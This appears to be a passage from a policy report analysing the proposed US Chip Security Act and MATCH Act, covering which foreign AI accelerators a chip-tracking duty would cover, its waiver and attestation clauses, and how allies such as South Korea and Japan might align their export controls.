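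In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to add the Act to the defence bill, along with two other measures aimed at China: the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking machines. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

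As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law, and negotiators had not released the final text, though Faisal expected it within days. The clauses below come from the June amendment, and any of them may change.

| Point | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the duty | 180 days | One year |
| What a chip needs | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, including audits and inventories |
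| Catch-all for unlisted chips | Chips with similar classification numbers | "Functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" |
| Who must give Commerce data | Holders of licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale or distribution |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Foreign competitors | No provision | Yearly assessment and a power to waive the duty |

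If the June text became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by about July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027. It could take until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them. These are maximum periods, and Rehman wants Commerce to move much faster.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that putting the Act into the defence bill has inhibited debate about it. That criticism seems fair for foreign designs, since the public argument has mostly been about whether anyone should track chips, and much less about whose chips the duty would cover.

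### Which chips and which shipments

A "covered integrated circuit product" is a product classified under 3A090, 4A090 or certain .z entries, or one that is functionally equivalent or substantially similar. The duty applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. FuriosaAI's RNGD would be covered, because it falls under 3A090 and FuriosaAI sells it for data centres.

The definition excludes "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", unless they are graphics processing units "or similar products". That clearly excludes an ordinary server processor from Fujitsu. But many of the newer foreign designers sell neural processing units, which the text doesn't mention. Commerce would surely call these similar to GPUs, though a company could dispute that. The drafters could prevent the dispute by adding the words "neural processing units".

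The duty applies when someone exports or reexports a covered chip, or transfers one within a foreign country. The amendment uses the definitions of these terms in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. That Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within one foreign country, and all three terms cover only items already subject to the Act's controls.

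When TSMC ships RNGD chips from Taiwan to a customer in Seoul, that is a reexport. Rebellions' case is less clear, because it has used Samsung's foundry. If Samsung makes a chip in Korea and a Korean data centre buys it, the chip never crosses a border, so the duty applies only if the first sale counts as a change of end user. Commerce would probably decide it does, but a company could object that a new chip has no earlier end user to change from.

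The amendment also exempts chips in the United States from the duty. A Korean chip sold in Korea could therefore need a security mechanism while an American chip sold in Texas does not. Washington has a practical reason for the exemption, since it wants to catch chips smuggled out of other countries. But an allied government would have trouble explaining at home why the rule covers only foreigners' domestic sales.

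### Whether "functionally equivalent" extends US reach

The catch-all can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, the duty covers any data-centre accelerator that does the same job as a 3A090 chip, even if the EAR did not previously apply to it. On the narrow reading, the catch-all extends the duty only to more kinds of chips that are already subject to the EAR.

The best argument for the broad reading is that "functionally equivalent" would otherwise be redundant. A chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds already falls under the listed entries, so "functionally equivalent" items must be other chips. The history of the text also supports the broad reading. In the 2025 bill, the catch-all concerned chips under classification numbers similar to the listed ones, and the June amendment changed this to similar items. Lawyers usually assume that such a change is deliberate. Congress can also extend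 its law abroad without waiting for a BIS regulation.

Even on the narrow reading, the catch-all would let Commerce cover a chip that a company had designed to fall just below a threshold, or one that BIS had moved to a new entry on the control list.

The borrowed definitions are a more serious problem for the broad reading. If a chip is not already subject to controls under the 2018 Act, shipping it from Taiwan to Malaysia is not a "reexport", however powerful the chip is. The mechanism's purpose also fits the narrow reading. The mechanism must show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted", and a diversion is illegal only if an existing rule forbids it.

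The waiver clause refers to "foreign covered integrated circuit products not covered by the requirements of this section". The phrase makes sense, despite looking like a mistake, if a foreign chip can meet the definition of a covered product without being subject to the requirements. Under the broad reading, there should be hardly any such chips.

American courts also presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress makes that clear. The amendment clearly applies to some shipments abroad, but a few words at the end of a definition are a weak basis for regulating every comparable chip in the world. Politicians don't seem to read the duty that broadly either. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described the duty on 3 December as a rule that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A Korean accelerator made in Taiwan may never enter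 the United States, so that description might not cover it.

The narrow reading is much stronger than the broad one. But the amendment carries over a section of the 2018 Act that exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so if BIS adopted the broad reading, a foreign designer might not be able to contest it until BIS tried to impose a penalty.

The choice makes no difference today for most allied accelerators, which are already subject to the EAR because of the machines used to make them. It does matter for weaker chips. Suppose a chip with a TPP of 1,600 and a die of 600 square millimetres, which falls in neither tier of 3A090, has very fast memory, and Commerce decides that it is equivalent to a listed chip for running finished models. If TSMC makes it in Arizona, it is of US origin and the duty applies on either reading. If TSMC makes it in Taiwan, it is not on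 the foreign direct product rule's list of outputs and will usually not be subject to the EAR, in which case only the broad reading would cover it.

The narrow reading also makes the statute's reach depend on a regulation. FuriosaAI's sales within Korea are subject to the EAR only because BIS has kept the foreign direct product rule worldwide in scope. If BIS narrowed the rule after a complaint from the Korean government, the statutory duty would no longer apply to those sales, even though Congress had not amended the Act.

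### Who would have to comply, and how

The amendment requires that the chip be secured but does not specify who must secure it. Commerce would have to decide that when it writes the regulations. The designer is the most likely candidate, since the amendment exempts companies that only fabricate chips. TSMC would have no duty to secure the chips it makes for FuriosaAI, and Samsung would have no duty to secure those it makes for Rebellions. Samsung would have to secure an accelerator it had designed itself.

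The exemption makes sense technically, because a foundry doesn't write the firmware. But it takes the duty away from the company BIS can influence most easily. Under the Act, BIS would have to deal directly with the designer in Seoul or Bristol.

The record-keeping clause partly makes up for this. Commerce may record the location and current user of every covered chip, and may demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the design, manufacture or sale of chips sent abroad. The 2025 bill allowed Commerce to demand information only from holders of licences or other authorisations, which would have missed a designer that sells only in allied countries. The June text seems to let BIS ask a foundry how many accelerators it made for each customer, even though the foundry has no duty to secure them. If a foundry reported 5,000 finished chips and the designer could account for only 4,200,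 BIS would know that 800 were unaccounted for.

Shao (2026), a law student writing in a New York University journal, criticised the 2025 bill for its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms. The June amendment addresses the enforcement problem by making any violation of the Act a violation of the 2018 export-control statute. A designer that ignored the duty would risk the same fines and trade bans as a smuggler.

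One clause prevents Commerce from reading the Act as an instruction to mandate location checks that require physical changes to the hardware. This spares a start-up from redesigning a chip it has just paid TSMC to make. However, a timed location check works only if the chip can prove its identity, and a secret key stored in ordinary software is easy to copy. Nvidia has already built identity checks into its chips, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on the H100. A designer whose chip has no protected key could not add one with a firmware update, and would have to rely on audits or inventories until it chose to change the silicon.

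The text lets Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties, depending on foreign policy, national security and the risk of diversion. This may be its most useful provision for a common rule, because Commerce could let a Korean company with 3,000 chips in Korean data centres meet the duty with a yearly count, but require location checks if the chips were in Malaysia. Commerce could probably also accept inspections by the Korean government. But the clause doesn't require Commerce to treat foreign and American designers alike, so a later administration could use it to require the more expensive mechanism from foreign designers.

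Commerce must also propose how the rules can work in countries with data localization or privacy laws, which restrict sending certain data abroad. One solution would be to put the server that times the chip's replies inside the country and send BIS only the result. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that timing methods can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. That is true of a single check, but a permanent American record of every chip's location and user is more sensitive, and the amendment lets Commerce keep one. The clause allows flexibility for countries with such laws but does not exempt them, so their governments would have to negotiate the details during the rulemaking.

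### How foreign competitors could undo the duty

The June amendment requires Commerce to assess every year how foreign covered chips compete with American ones. It also lets Commerce waive any requirement of the Act, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, if it finds that:

- the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with US national security interests; and
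- Commerce's other export-control powers have not dealt sufficiently with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the duty.

Commerce must notify Congress at least 30 days before using the waiver and include a detailed quantitative analysis in the notice, but Congress does not vote on the waiver. The amendment gives no figure for a sufficient volume, and the waiver has no expiry date.

Suppose a foreign designer sells accelerators that fall just below the thresholds, advertises that they don't report their location, and wins about 1% of the market. Nvidia then shows Commerce a list of Gulf customers who have switched. If Commerce makes the three findings, it can lift the duty for everyone, including the American companies that sell most of the world's accelerators. The clause doesn't limit the waiver to the Gulf or to the products that lost sales.

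This gives American companies different incentives. A company that accepts the duty wants its foreign rivals covered too, while one that wants to drop the duty benefits if a few rivals are not covered. If an allied government exempts its own start-up because the exemption seems too small to matter, Commerce could still count that start-up's chips towards a waiver.

The third finding offers some protection because Commerce has to show that its existing powers were not enough, which suggests that it should first try to bring the foreign chips under the EAR. A government that refuses to regulate its designers might therefore face a wider American rule before US officials considered a waiver.

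Huawei is more likely to trigger a waiver than any allied company, because it probably sells far more chips, but it is unclear whether its chips would count. BIS treats them as subject to the EAR, so the requirement formally applies to them, though Huawei would ignore it. On a strict reading, the chips are therefore covered and can't justify a waiver. A Commerce Department that wanted to grant one could argue that an unenforceable rule doesn't cover them.

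### An easier option for American operators

The amendment accepts several kinds of chip security mechanism, including timed location checks, on-site audits, and periodic attestations by an operator that all its chips are accounted for. An operator's attestation is a statement by a company, which is different from the signed report a chip generates about itself. Operator attestation is likely to be the cheapest option for a large operator that already keeps good records.

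The attestation can come from a company headquartered in the United States, from its subsidiary, or from another entity that Commerce considers reliable. The option also requires the operator to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, from operation and repair to disposal, but this condition refers only to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. A Korean operator that Commerce considers reliable might therefore be free of the condition, or might be unable to meet it and so unable to use the option, and the drafters probably intended neither result.

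The test depends on where the operator is headquartered, not where the chip designer is. If Microsoft installed Korean accelerators in a data centre in Seoul, it could attest for them. A Korean cloud company with the same chips, also in Seoul, would need Commerce's approval first, or would have to arrange audits or location checks.

That disadvantages foreign designers because of who their customers are. American cloud companies buy a large share of Nvidia's chips and could cover their foreign data centres with paperwork. A young Korean or British designer is more likely to sell first to operators in its own country, which don't qualify automatically. If an audit adds to the cost of each installation, a British operator has one more reason to rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company instead of buying a few hundred chips from a British start-up.

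The preference for American companies is defensible because BIS can punish them for false statements much more easily than foreign ones, and it already has information about the largest operators. But a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how well it controls its chips. The condition about secure control is a better test, and Commerce could apply it to any company.

### Feasibility and trust

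The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays that statement from MIT Technology Review, and a different account from Representative Bill Foster of Illinois. According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives said of proposed safeguards, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Foster co-sponsors the bill and has an interest in making this claim, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

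Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance overhaul is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee.

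Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for customers who refuse. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That must be a small part of what Nvidia's customers own, since the company shipped nearly 30 times as many H100 equivalents in one quarter of 2025. Voltgrid News also relays a report that the signed statements the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

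Customers may accept tracking if it helps them get chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly promise to use the tool if it led to approvals. The tool is free and open source, so a foreign designer could perhaps borrow some of the approach.

Even so, Nvidia's condition is a contract term that Nvidia can change. A Korean neocloud with both Nvidia and Rebellions chips would have to track only the Nvidia ones. An American neocloud's data centre in Malaysia appears to be exempt, because the condition depends on the provider's nationality. The condition does show that the largest designer can run a location system. A company with 100 engineers would find it harder, and the industry association's doubts are more convincing for such companies than for Nvidia.

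The CSET study that favoured timed replies recommends that BIS initially accept any method that passes all four of CSET's tests. Tavenner says inventory tools fall short on security, but the June amendment accepts inventories and company attestations. Small foreign designers may need these easier options at first, but Commerce shouldn't treat them as equal to a location check.

Timed replies have limits too. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a third-hand report in Voltgrid News. That is enough to show that a chip hasn't gone from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it may not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Location also can't reveal that a Chinese company is renting the chip remotely. CSET claims only that the method would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

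Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and would depend on reliable international cooperation. The amendment doesn't require real-time tracking, so the first objection only partly applies. The objection about cooperation is harder to answer, because inspectors need permission to enter and a server that times replies has to be near the chips.

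Shao worries that an early deadline would force companies to install existing location technologies despite their well-known security weaknesses. The extra months and the option of audits in the June text make this less likely, but the text still refers to techniques feasible on the date of enactment. It doesn't specify whether a technique feasible for Nvidia counts as feasible for a start-up.

Foreign buyers may worry more about what the American government could do with the mechanism. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The amendment provides only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and a separate clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* therefore overstates the protection when it replies that the Act explicitly forbids such features.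 A government in Seoul or London that wanted a prohibition would have to ask for one.

### Three changes to the draft

The most important change would be to set the duty's scope in the statute. Congress could apply it to every data-centre accelerator that meets the 3A090 thresholds and is the direct product of US technology, software or equipment, regardless of who designed it or where it is going. BIS could keep the power to add weaker chips, provided it published the technical test and applied it to all designers. This would end the argument over the term "functionally equivalent" and prevent BIS from dropping foreign designs by amending a regulation. Allied governments objected to worldwide licensing in 2025 and would probably object to this too, although having to account for chips is less burdensome than having to ask permission. The change would also give chipmakers another reason to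 look for machines without American technology.

Congress should also remove the preference for American headquarters. Any operator that met published standards of control could then attest for its chips, and Commerce could accept a certificate from a foreign government that imposes an equivalent duty. Korean and British designers would no longer be at a disadvantage because of who their customers are, and their governments would have a reason to pass similar laws. But BIS would have to use staff it needs for smuggling cases to check how well those governments certify chips, because a careless partner could certify chips that had already disappeared.

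Finally, the waiver needs limits. Commerce could waive the duty only for the products and markets where uncovered chips were taking sales, only for a year at a time, and only after asking the foreign designer's government to adopt the duty. American companies would then be at a disadvantage for longer, perhaps for several quarters while the governments talked, and some might go back to opposing the Act.

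## Giving allies a deadline, with US extraterritorial rules as the fallback

Talks with a foreign designer's government could go on for years, but the United States can limit them by asking allies to adopt rules equivalent to its own by a certain date. It exempts allies that do so from the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, and applies the rule to exports from the others. This method has been used only for the machines that make chips, and some parts of it would have to change to work on companies that design chips.

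### How the Netherlands and Japan aligned their rules

In October 2022 the United States stopped its own toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA risked losing those customers to ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. In late January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding, which they never published.

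Japan announced in March 2023 that it would add 23 types of equipment to its control list, effective 23 July. Exporters need a licence for every destination, with simpler procedures for about 40 friendly ones, so the rule restricts sales to China without naming it. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. It covered ASML's newer immersion machines, which print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, and some equipment for depositing thin layers. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence.

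After the January understanding, Japan took 177 days to bring its new controls into force and the Netherlands took 217, although both governments were willing and only had to extend existing controls. ASML could also keep delivering under licences it already held until the end of 2023. Chinese customers used the time to buy equipment, and accounted for nearly half of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of that year.

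US and Dutch rules still didn't match in October 2023, when the United States claimed control over two of ASML's older immersion lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any controlled American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The claim would lapse if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague instead of Washington for export licenses. This is the best evidence that the method can work, though it took 11 months and involved one company.

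Servicing remained the largest difference between the American rules and those of the Netherlands and Japan. The American rules also barred US citizens and companies from helping to run advanced Chinese chip factories. The Dutch and Japanese rules mostly controlled goods, software and technology, so non-American engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep repairing machines already in China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, complains that American toolmakers still face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

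### The countries exempted in December 2024

In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. A listed machine made anywhere could need a US licence for export to China if it contained even one chip made with American technology, as practically every modern machine does. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and most of the EU, but did not exempt those from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia or India.

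In principle, a country qualified for the list by having comparable controls or being ready to adopt them. BIS published no scoring, and the list does not appear to be the result of an audit. It consists of country group A:5, the closer partners, minus Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey. Iceland and Luxembourg are on it, though neither has a significant toolmaking industry. South Korea has one, but because it was left off, its companies needed US licences that their Japanese competitors did not.

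This is an awkward precedent for chip designers. Three of the seven relevant jurisdictions were left out, and a ministry in Seoul that wanted to be included had no published criteria to meet.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would write the method into law with set dates. Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced the House bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska introduced the Senate bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

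The Commerce and State departments first list equipment that no "country of concern", chiefly China, can make both in volume and to the standard of the market leader. Under the Senate bill, China makes enough of a tool if its output would meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern, and the tool is good enough if a chipmaker elsewhere would be indifferent between it and the leading product. Both bills also name some equipment outright, including all immersion machines, which the Netherlands only partly restricts today, as van Gerven (2026) notes in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

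American diplomats then ask every "allied supplier country", meaning any friendly country that makes listed equipment, to adopt the same controls or others with "the same practical effect". Allies have 150 days to do so, and the agencies can extend the deadline once if they certify that an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. If an ally misses the deadline, the United States claims jurisdiction over its equipment directly, or restricts how anyone may use the American parts in it. An ally that aligns later can get these controls lifted, but Commerce must reimpose them within 60 days of a finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

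The U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it on 22 April, using the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Point | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
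| Certification | All allies together | Each ally separately | All allies together |
| Servicing restricted factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, no stated policy of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The certification row matters because one country's failure to align can affect companies in a country that has aligned. Under the House texts, the fallback starts unless the agencies certify that every allied supplier country has aligned. Most of the fallback then applies only to equipment from countries that haven't, but the licence requirement for servicing has no such limit. If Japan complied fully and the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron's engineers could still need American licences. The agencies could lift the requirement for Japan but wouldn't have to.

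The Senate bill avoids this by judging each country separately. But before imposing the fallback on a country, the agencies must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially undermine US national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with that country could block the fallback by withholding either certification, although it would miss a statutory deadline. Under the House texts, the fallback takes effect if the administration does nothing.

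In June Baumgartner proposed adding a version of the committee text to the House defence bill. His amendment told the agencies to consult allies when choosing the equipment, and let the agencies keep their certifications confidential. Confidentiality could help a government that wants to cooperate without appearing to give in, but people outside a few congressional committees would find it harder to check which countries had aligned.

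The Senate was the first chamber to take up the measure in its defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported in July that the Senate manager's amendment would include it. In August, three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the measure in the final bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

As of 4 December 2026, the Act was still not law, and its reported terms gave partners 150 days to align. Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. Negotiators seem to have taken the deadline from the Senate and the softer servicing terms from the House.

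Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the Act as moving decisions from the Commerce Department to Congress. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* goes further and argues that no future administration could undo the controls on its own. That would be true for only five years if the House's expiry clause survives. ChinaTalk also treats the servicing clause as the most important, but negotiators have weakened it.

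### How the governments and companies responded

In April, ASML and the Dutch foreign ministry both declined to comment, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. But in November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says the government formally rejected the bill on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk.

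Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some asked for protective measures at the European level, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying the trade paper Digitimes. It also reports ASML's view that a blockade would speed up Chinese tool development. ASML has an interest in that argument, since China provides about 20% of its revenue this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

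Neither the Japanese government nor Tokyo Electron appears to have taken a public position. One reason may be that the House committee removed several restrictions in April, including countrywide curbs on cryogenic etch tools, according to Freifeld at Reuters. Tokyo Electron had a stake in those curbs because it makes these tools, as does Lam Research. The tools cut deep, narrow holes in very cold silicon. Japan may still object but prefer to do so in private.

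Chow reported that China denounced the MATCH Act in July, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, calling the American curbs a threat to global supply chains.

### A timetable for designers

To use the method on designers, Congress would have to write a similar procedure for accelerators, or BIS would have to adopt one by regulation. Copying the 150-day deadline would be a mistake, because allies could have to match a US rule that didn't yet exist. If Congress passed both the procedure and the Chip Security Act and the president signed them on 31 December 2026, the allies' deadline would be 30 May 2027, but Commerce would have until the end of that year to finish its own chip security rule.

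The allies' period should therefore start when the American rule is final. The 2023 record also favours 240 days over 150, because neither Japan nor the Netherlands would have met the shorter deadline even from the day of their political agreement. A possible timetable, assuming that Commerce takes the full year, is:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The law takes effect and talks begin |
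| 31 March 2027 | Commerce and State list the countries where companies design chips covered by 3A090 |
| 30 June 2027 | BIS shows allies a draft of the minimum duty |
| 31 December 2027 | BIS issues its final rule, and the allies' 240 days begin |
| 27 August 2028 | The agencies certify each country or name it as not aligned |
| 26 October 2028 | Any 60-day extension ends |
| 1 January 2029 | The US duty applies to new shipments by designers from countries that have not aligned |

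Suppose Britain has a chip security law in force by July 2028, while South Korea's bill is still in committee. The agencies certify Britain in August and give South Korea an extension, but it misses the new deadline. A British designer such as Fractile now deals only with a British regulator. BIS sends FuriosaAI a letter explaining its obligations, as it would to foreign toolmakers under the House version of the MATCH Act. From January 2029, each RNGD chip that TSMC ships for FuriosaAI needs an approved security mechanism, even if the customer is in Seoul. If South Korea's law takes effect in March, the US requirement ends for Korean designers.

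On this timetable, a common rule takes more than two years to arrive. A start-up could use much of that time to prepare a location check for its next chip, or at least to keep proper records of the current one. But buyers who want untracked chips would also know the date and could stockpile before it, as China did with Dutch chipmaking machines in 2023. Officials could reduce the incentive to stockpile by requiring owners to register any covered chip bought after the final rule is published, including those delivered before 2029.

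### What carries over from toolmakers to designers

The exemptions for equipment depend on the country a machine is shipped from. That works for ASML, which ships from the Netherlands. But a British-designed accelerator usually ships from Taiwan, so the same test would depend on Taiwan's law, not Britain's. A version for designers would have to depend on where the designer is headquartered, and preferably on where its ultimate parent is too. BIS already uses headquarters to decide which designers can get authorised status under its foundry rule. For a company like Graphcore, which is British but Japanese-owned, the rule would have to specify which government is responsible.

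The definition of an ally needs changing too. Under the MATCH Act, an ally is any friendly country that makes listed equipment, which in practice means a handful of governments. A similar definition for chips would add a new country whenever a start-up there finished a design. A separate chip-export amendment to the House defence bill instead uses a fixed list, Country Group A in the EAR. That group covers all seven jurisdictions, including Israel and India, which the December 2024 list left out. With a fixed list, governments know early that the deadline applies to them, but being on it shouldn't count as proof of alignment.

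The United States has, if anything, more leverage over chip designers than over ASML. ASML is the only supplier of machines that American chipmakers need, so Washington can't push it too far without hurting Intel and Micron. Nobody in the United States depends on RNGD, so Washington could cut off its production with little harm to American companies. But like other EAR penalties, a cutoff is so severe that it would be hard to threaten over a minor breach.

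This method is harder to use with chip designers because more governments are involved. In 2023 the United States needed the cooperation of only two governments, and most of the trade involved a few large companies with experienced export lawyers. Chip designers are spread over at least seven jurisdictions, and some have never applied for a licence. Certifying all the jurisdictions together, as the House texts do for toolmakers, would be a poor choice because a delay in one small country could trigger the fallback for everyone.

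The hardest difference is that the equipment controls restrict sales to China but not a Dutch sale to a German factory, while a chip security requirement would apply even to a Korean chip in a Korean data centre. Seoul could reasonably ask what American interest that sale affects, and the answer is that the chip might be resold later. This argument is weaker than the one the United States made to the Dutch, and officials should expect more resistance to it.

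The exemption is also worth less to chip designers than it was to ASML. When the Netherlands took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i, ASML could deal with its own government about exports to a valuable market. A Korean designer that sells mainly at home would exchange a US requirement for an identical Korean one. Its regulator would speak its language and keep its customer data in Korea, but those benefits are hardly enough to make a company lobby for the law.

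The Senate bill refers to "positive incentives" for allies, which suggests a remedy. FuriosaAI needs a US licence to sell RNGD in Saudi Arabia. If South Korea adopted the duty and applied the same licensing policy, BIS could accept a Korean licence for that sale. FuriosaAI would then have a commercial reason to want the two countries' rules to align. BIS would give up a decision it now controls, so it would probably want to try this with one country and one market first.

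### How the method could fail

Resentment is the most visible danger, and the Dutch reaction shows how quickly it can grow. A government that might have adopted a rule willingly may refuse once a foreign legislature sets the deadline. The Act's supporters reply that allies move slowly without one. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, Representative Rich McCormick says the aim is for allies to stand "shoulder-to-shoulder" with the United States. The Senate text itself calls a diplomatic agreement the best and most sustainable path.

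The supporters are probably right that a deadline would get allies to act faster. The Netherlands added the two older machines to its control list after the United States had claimed jurisdiction over them. But that deadline was implicit, and the Dutch could present the change as taking back control. A public countdown in an American statute would make it harder for allies to do the same, so a version for chip designers would do better to set the dates in a BIS rule written after consulting the allies.

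An ally can also pass a law but fail to enforce it. The House committee would count weak "licensing administration policies or practices" as grounds for reimposing American controls. It also approved H.R. 4505, a separate bill to station more BIS export control officers abroad, according to the committee's record for 22 April. Both measures would help, but someone first has to notice the poor enforcement. For accelerators, BIS could compare a foundry's count of finished chips with the number an allied regulator has on record. This would be cheaper than sending officers and harder for either side to dispute.

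Companies might instead remove American technology from their products. The MATCH Act is written to make partial removal pointless. Any American content would bring a product under US rules, as would a single chip presumed to come from American tools, whereas the ordinary de minimis limit for China is 25%. There is little public evidence of ASML or Tokyo Electron removing American parts. Accelerator designers have even less chance of doing so, because the American machines belong to the foundry. A strict rule also gives China more reason to build its own machines. Supporters accept that risk because they expect China to need years to do it. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says China "likely won't be able to" make its own advanced chips without imported tools "for years to come."

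China could also punish the allies that comply. In October 2025 it announced its own extraterritorial rule, which would require a Chinese licence for foreign goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It suspended the rule the following month after a deal with the United States, but it could easily renew the threat, and an ally would have less bargaining power than Washington. Supporters can point out that China needs the toolmakers too. According to a House committee report that NTD cites, China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, which was 39% of the main suppliers' revenue.

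That reply offers some reassurance to ASML but little to a start-up, which sells nothing China needs. Unlike the equipment controls, though, a location check doesn't take away anything China can lawfully buy. If China retaliated against South Korea over accelerators, it would more likely target Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large memory factories in China, than FuriosaAI. The Korean government would therefore have to weigh the risk to those two companies before adopting a rule for its smallest chip companies.

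## Securing the requirement in South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan both have companies that design accelerators above the 3A090 thresholds. Both governments control exports through lists they can change without a vote in parliament, so each could attach conditions to exported chips fairly quickly. Neither has an obvious way to attach them to chips that are not exported or that ship directly from Taiwan to a foreign customer.

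The factory's location therefore matters almost as much as the designer's nationality. The table lists the main current chips, with TPP calculated from the speeds their designers advertise.

| Designer | Chip | Foundry | TPP | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions (Korea) | Atom | Samsung | 1,024 | Neither |
| Rebellions | Rebel100 | Samsung | About 16,000 | 3A090.a |
| FuriosaAI (Korea) | RNGD | TSMC | 4,096 | 3A090.a, on density |
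| DeepX (Korea) | DX-M1 | Samsung | 200 | Neither |
| Preferred Networks (Japan) | MN-Core 2 | TSMC | About 6,300 | 3A090.a |
| Fujitsu (Japan) | Monaka, due in 2027 | TSMC | Not an accelerator | Probably neither |

### The Korean designers

Rebellions is the better connected of Korea's two main designers of data-centre chips. Samsung and SK Hynix both own shares in it. Customers in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States have installed its Atom chips, according to *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026). The company planned to start shipping the much faster Rebel100 in the second half of 2026, according to *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (Wang, 2026). The Rebel100 has about the same TPP as Nvidia's H100, so a Saudi customer who could buy the original Atom without a US licence under 3A090 would need one for the Rebel100.

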